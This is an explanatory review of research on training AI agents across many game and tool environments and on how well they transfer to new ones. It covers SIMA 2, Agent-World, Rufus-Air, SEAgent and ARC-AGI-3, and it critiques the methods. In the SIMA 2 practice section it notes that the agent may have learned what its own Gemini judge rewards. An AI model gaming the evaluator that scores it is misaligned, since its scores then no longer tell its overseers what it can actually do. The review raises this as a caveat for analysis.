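SIMA 2 still has trouble with long, multi-step tasks, with precise mouse and keyboard control, and with recognising things in complicated scenes. Its memory also covers only a short stretch of play, because a longer memory would slow its reactions. The team partly worked around this by having Gemini Pro watch the game and send SIMA 2 instructions.

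In more informal trials, a person guided SIMA 2 through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game with a suction tool unfamiliar to the agent. SIMA 2 also walked to named places in photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that produces interactive worlds on request. The team gives no success rates for these trials, so it is unclear how often the agent succeeds at such tasks.

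### What Gemini already knew

SIMA 2 had never acted in Minecraft, but its underlying Gemini model was very probably trained on some of the many guides, forum posts and videos about the game on the internet. The SIMA Team describes the Minecraft test as a way to find out how far the agent can use this knowledge. For example, the agent may already know that it needs a pickaxe to mine coal, so it does not have to discover this by playing. The test therefore shows whether the agent can act in a game it has not practised, but not whether it can cope with a game it knows nothing about.

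ASKA is a better test in this respect, because it came out in June 2024 and far less has been written about it. But players had a year and a half to publish guides before SIMA 2 appeared, and the team does not report searching Gemini's pretraining data for them. ASKA also resembles Valheim, one of the training games. Both are Viking survival games in which the player gathers wood, crafts tools and builds shelters.

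Four agents in the study differ in their pretraining and in whether they learned to act:

| Agent | Pretraining | Training to act | Familiar environments | ASKA and Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash-Lite | Language and images | None | 3.2% success | Not reported |
| Gemini Pro | Language and images | None | 7.0% success | Not reported |
| SIMA 1 | Images only | Yes | About half of SIMA 2's rate | Basic ASKA tasks, 2 of 50 kinds in Minecraft |
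| SIMA 2 | Language and images | Yes | Close to experienced players | Harder ASKA tasks, 26 of 50 kinds in Minecraft |

Pretraining alone was not enough for the two Gemini models. They may have known a good deal about the games, but they could rarely turn this knowledge into the right key presses, even after the team had put considerable effort into the prompts. These figures apply to the Gemini models of 2025 and do not show how well later models would do without further training.

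SIMA 2 does better than SIMA 1 in new games, although the two trained on almost the same set of games. This suggests that pretraining helps a great deal, but SIMA 2 also had reinforcement learning, written reasoning and a different network. Training SIMA 2's network from random weights on the same gameplay would show how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

The study also does not show whether training in ten environments worked better than training in one, because the team did not compare agents trained on different numbers of games. Training in Valheim alone might have been enough for much of what SIMA 2 did in ASKA.

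### Practice without human demonstrations

The team then let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA. One Gemini model proposed tasks, and another scored recordings of the attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 trained on its own scored attempts. At first it succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training it succeeded at all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

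The same Gemini-based judge supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the agent may partly have learned what this judge rewards. In a separate check that did not depend on the judge, a person instructed the agent through the early stages of ASKA. After practice, the agent got much further than before, building a shelter within an hour.

The same method also produced some transfer between Genie 3 scenes. After practising in urban scenes, SIMA 2 scored higher on most tasks in natural landscapes where it had not practised.

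### Generated environments for agents that use tools

Many language-model agents work through tools rather than in game worlds. Tools are functions that the model calls by name, for example to look up an order or book a flight. Text also gives these environments a shared interface, and a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides a uniform way to describe the tools. Developers cannot let an untrained agent operate the systems of real shops and airlines, so they generate many simulated versions, much as DeepMind generated XLand's games.

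In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,978 such environments with 19,822 tools. Each environment consists of a database and the tools that read or change it. The environments' themes come from descriptions of real MCP services, documentation for other tools, and product plans from various industries. For each theme, an AI agent collects data from the web and organises them into a database. Another agent then writes the tools and a set of tests for each one. The researchers keep a tool if it runs and passes more than half of its tests, which is a lenient standard.

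One way to make a task is to take a random walk through the tools. A language model rates how closely each pair is connected. A tool that needs another's output gets a weight of 3, one that could use it gets 2, and an unrelated one gets 1. If the walk chooses in proportion to these weights and there is one tool of each kind, it moves to the dependent tool half the time, the loosely connected one a third of the time, and the unrelated one a sixth of the time. The system runs the resulting chain of calls to get the correct answer, and a language model writes a request that requires this chain without naming the tools.

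In the other method, a language model writes a difficult request, a program that solves it and a second that checks solutions. This allows tasks with loops and conditions, such as cancelling every order above a certain price.

An agent then attempts each task five times, and the task stays only if at least two attempts succeed. A task that the agent solves 20% of the time has about a 26% chance of passing this check. The check removes many broken tasks, but also some working tasks that are too hard for the agent.

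### How the results change with the number of environments

Dong and colleagues used these environments to train two sizes of Qwen3. The models first imitated 40,000 recordings of a stronger model and then went through reinforcement learning. The tests came from other developers. These are some of the success rates for the version with 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
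| τ²-Bench, shop customer service | 34.0% | 72.8% |
| τ²-Bench, telephone company | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 26.5% | 40.0% |
| MCP-Mark, Postgres database | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| MCP-Mark, files | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| MCP-Mark, GitHub | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| MCP-Mark, Notion | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| MCP-Mark, web browser | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The paper's average for τ²-Bench after training is 61.8%, but the three parts average 54.6%.

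Training improved performance in environments outside the generated set, but unevenly. Within MCP-Mark, the gains were largest for databases and files, which the training environments are also built from. The model did not improve at controlling a web browser. The 14-billion-parameter version scored higher than the smaller one on databases and files, but the same on GitHub, Notion and the browser. On one group of simple tool-calling tests, the smaller model's score fell from 90.2% to 83.3%.

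To measure the effect of breadth, Dong and colleagues trained models on between 0 and 1,978 environments and averaged their scores on four outside tests. The average rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The largest improvements came between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, and environments beyond 500 added less. The web search score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%, which accounts for about half of the increase in the average.

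The model trained on no environments appears to be the original Qwen3, since the two have the same average. The total increase therefore includes the benefit of any further training, including imitation of a stronger model. The improvement from 10 environments upwards is better evidence that breadth helps. But this comparison also requires every model to have been trained on the same number of examples, and the paper does not state whether they were.

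Dong and colleagues also tried to target the model's weaknesses in training. An AI agent examined the model's failures on newly generated tasks and produced more tasks of the kinds the model had failed. Two rounds of this raised the larger model's score on the Postgres test from 29.5% to 38.1%. There was no comparison with a model trained for equally long on ordinary tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from targeting weaknesses.

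### A separate training stage in Rufus-Air

Agent World Model (AWM), another collection, has 10,000 tasks in 1,000 generated environments. In one environment, an imitation music service, the agent has to make a playlist of an artist's most popular songs. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, a Qwen3 model of the same size trained on AWM scored 34.4% on τ²-Bench, against 26.2% for the original model, but did no better than the original on the other two groups of tests.

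Researchers at Amazon saw larger gains from training on these tasks with a much larger model, which has 106 billion parameters. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training as a series of stages, one of which is AWM. The researchers first removed every task that neither their model nor a stronger one had ever solved. They then removed the tasks that their model always or never solved, which left about 2,000. The reward is 1 if the database is in the right state at the end of the task and 0 otherwise.

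They tested the model just before and just after this stage. Its score rose from 35.0% to 42.8% on MCP-Atlas, an outside test of tool use, and from 74.0% to 83.8% on the retail part of τ²-Bench. Scores for mathematics, science, coding and following instructions rose slightly. Both versions had the same pretraining, so pretraining alone cannot explain the gains.

However, the outside tests were partly familiar to the model. In an earlier stage of training, it had imitated about 3.6 million examples of tool use, some from a collection built around τ²-Bench. A search for copied text found no overlap with either test, so the model had probably not memorised the answers, but it may well have practised similar conversations with customers.

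The AWM stage also does not isolate the effect of breadth, because Chang and colleagues did not compare 2,000 tasks from many environments with 2,000 from only a few. The model may mainly have needed practice in making long series of tool calls and recovering from errors, which a handful of environments might have provided.

### Several programs at once

Breadth can also hinder learning. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate five programs using the screen, mouse and keyboard: a code editor, an image editor, a media player, a word processor and a presentation program. A language model generates tasks of increasing difficulty, and another model evaluates the attempts.

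| Training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 11.3% |
| One agent, all five programs from the start | 30.6% |
| Five specialists, one for each program | 32.2% |
| One agent that imitates the specialists | 27.9% |
| The same agent after further training on all five programs | 34.5% |

Specialist agents did only slightly better overall than a single agent trained on all the programs, although Sun and colleagues say that the single agent struggled to learn in several programs together. The published percentages are consistent with about 136 test tasks, in which case the specialists solved about two more. In the image editor, the single agent was slightly ahead.

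The merged agent has a clearer lead, of about five tasks, over the agent trained directly. It was still behind the specialists after imitation alone and overtook them only with further training. Sun and colleagues suggest that it had acquired better planning and general knowledge of software from the specialists. It also benefited from the practice that went into training them, so giving the directly trained agent an equal amount would show whether the order of training matters or only the amount.

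All five programs appeared in training, so these results concern combining skills rather than transfer to new software. Sun and colleagues did find transfer in the model that judges the attempts. It learned from 860 examples, all from the Chrome browser. Of the attempts it judged successful in the office and professional programs, 69% had in fact succeeded, compared with 24% for the untrained model. The untrained model did worse with more screenshots, so the examples may mainly have taught the judging model to follow a long series of images, a skill that does not depend on the program.

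### Games whose rules the player has to discover

A game with newly invented rules reduces the problem of prior knowledge, because no guide to it exists. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, is a collection of abstract, turn-based games of this kind. The player receives no instructions and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The main test uses games that are not public.

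Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly during 2026. Some months before the autumn, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*), and in December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Tufa Labs won a separate competition for open-source systems that can run offline, with a score of 72.56%.

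The benchmark also measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a human baseline. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and the baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed the level. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could solve the games.

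Counting actions measures how much experience of a game the player needs. It ignores the thinking between actions, so a model can compute for a long time before each move without lowering its measured efficiency. This is a reasonable way to measure learning from little experience, but a model that is efficient by this measure can still be expensive to run. The test runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, while the people received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

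These near-perfect scores depend on how the model keeps its memory. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other setup, the provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. At the same high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% with the adapter. The weights were identical, so the difference cannot come from pretraining or the range of training tasks.

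On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra developed a shorthand in its notes for the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent also had to find hidden rules by experiment, but it already knew its goal and had practised 25 billion tasks made from the same parts, so ARC-AGI-3 is a stricter test of learning something new.

The games are still simpler than most real environments. ARC Prize points out that they have fixed rules, closed goals and no randomness. Its tests also compare only finished models, so the results do not show how GPT-6 Astra acquired its ability. The ability may come from pretraining on text about games and puzzles, from reinforcement learning on a wide range of problems, or from both.

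### The comparison that is still missing

Pretraining and breadth may also depend on each other. Take four agents that differ only in these two respects, and suppose they have the following success rates in a new environment:

| | Trained to act in one environment | Trained to act in many |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 2% | 6% |
| Pretrained | 12% | 40% |

In this invented example, breadth adds 4 percentage points without pretraining and 28 with it. An experiment with only one of the two rows would be misleading about how much breadth helps in general. Controlled studies such as Banyan compare agents without pretraining, while Agent-World comes close to making the same comparison for pretrained models. They use different environments and tests, so their results cannot simply go into one table. None of the studies described here includes all four agents.

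Training a large model twice, once with material about games and once without any, would be very expensive. A cheaper experiment could start from one pretrained model and vary only the number of training games, keeping the total amount of play constant. The test games could have invented rules, or be familiar games with altered rules, so that the model could not rely on what it had read about them. This would isolate the effect of training a pretrained model on more games, but it would not show how much pretraining contributes.
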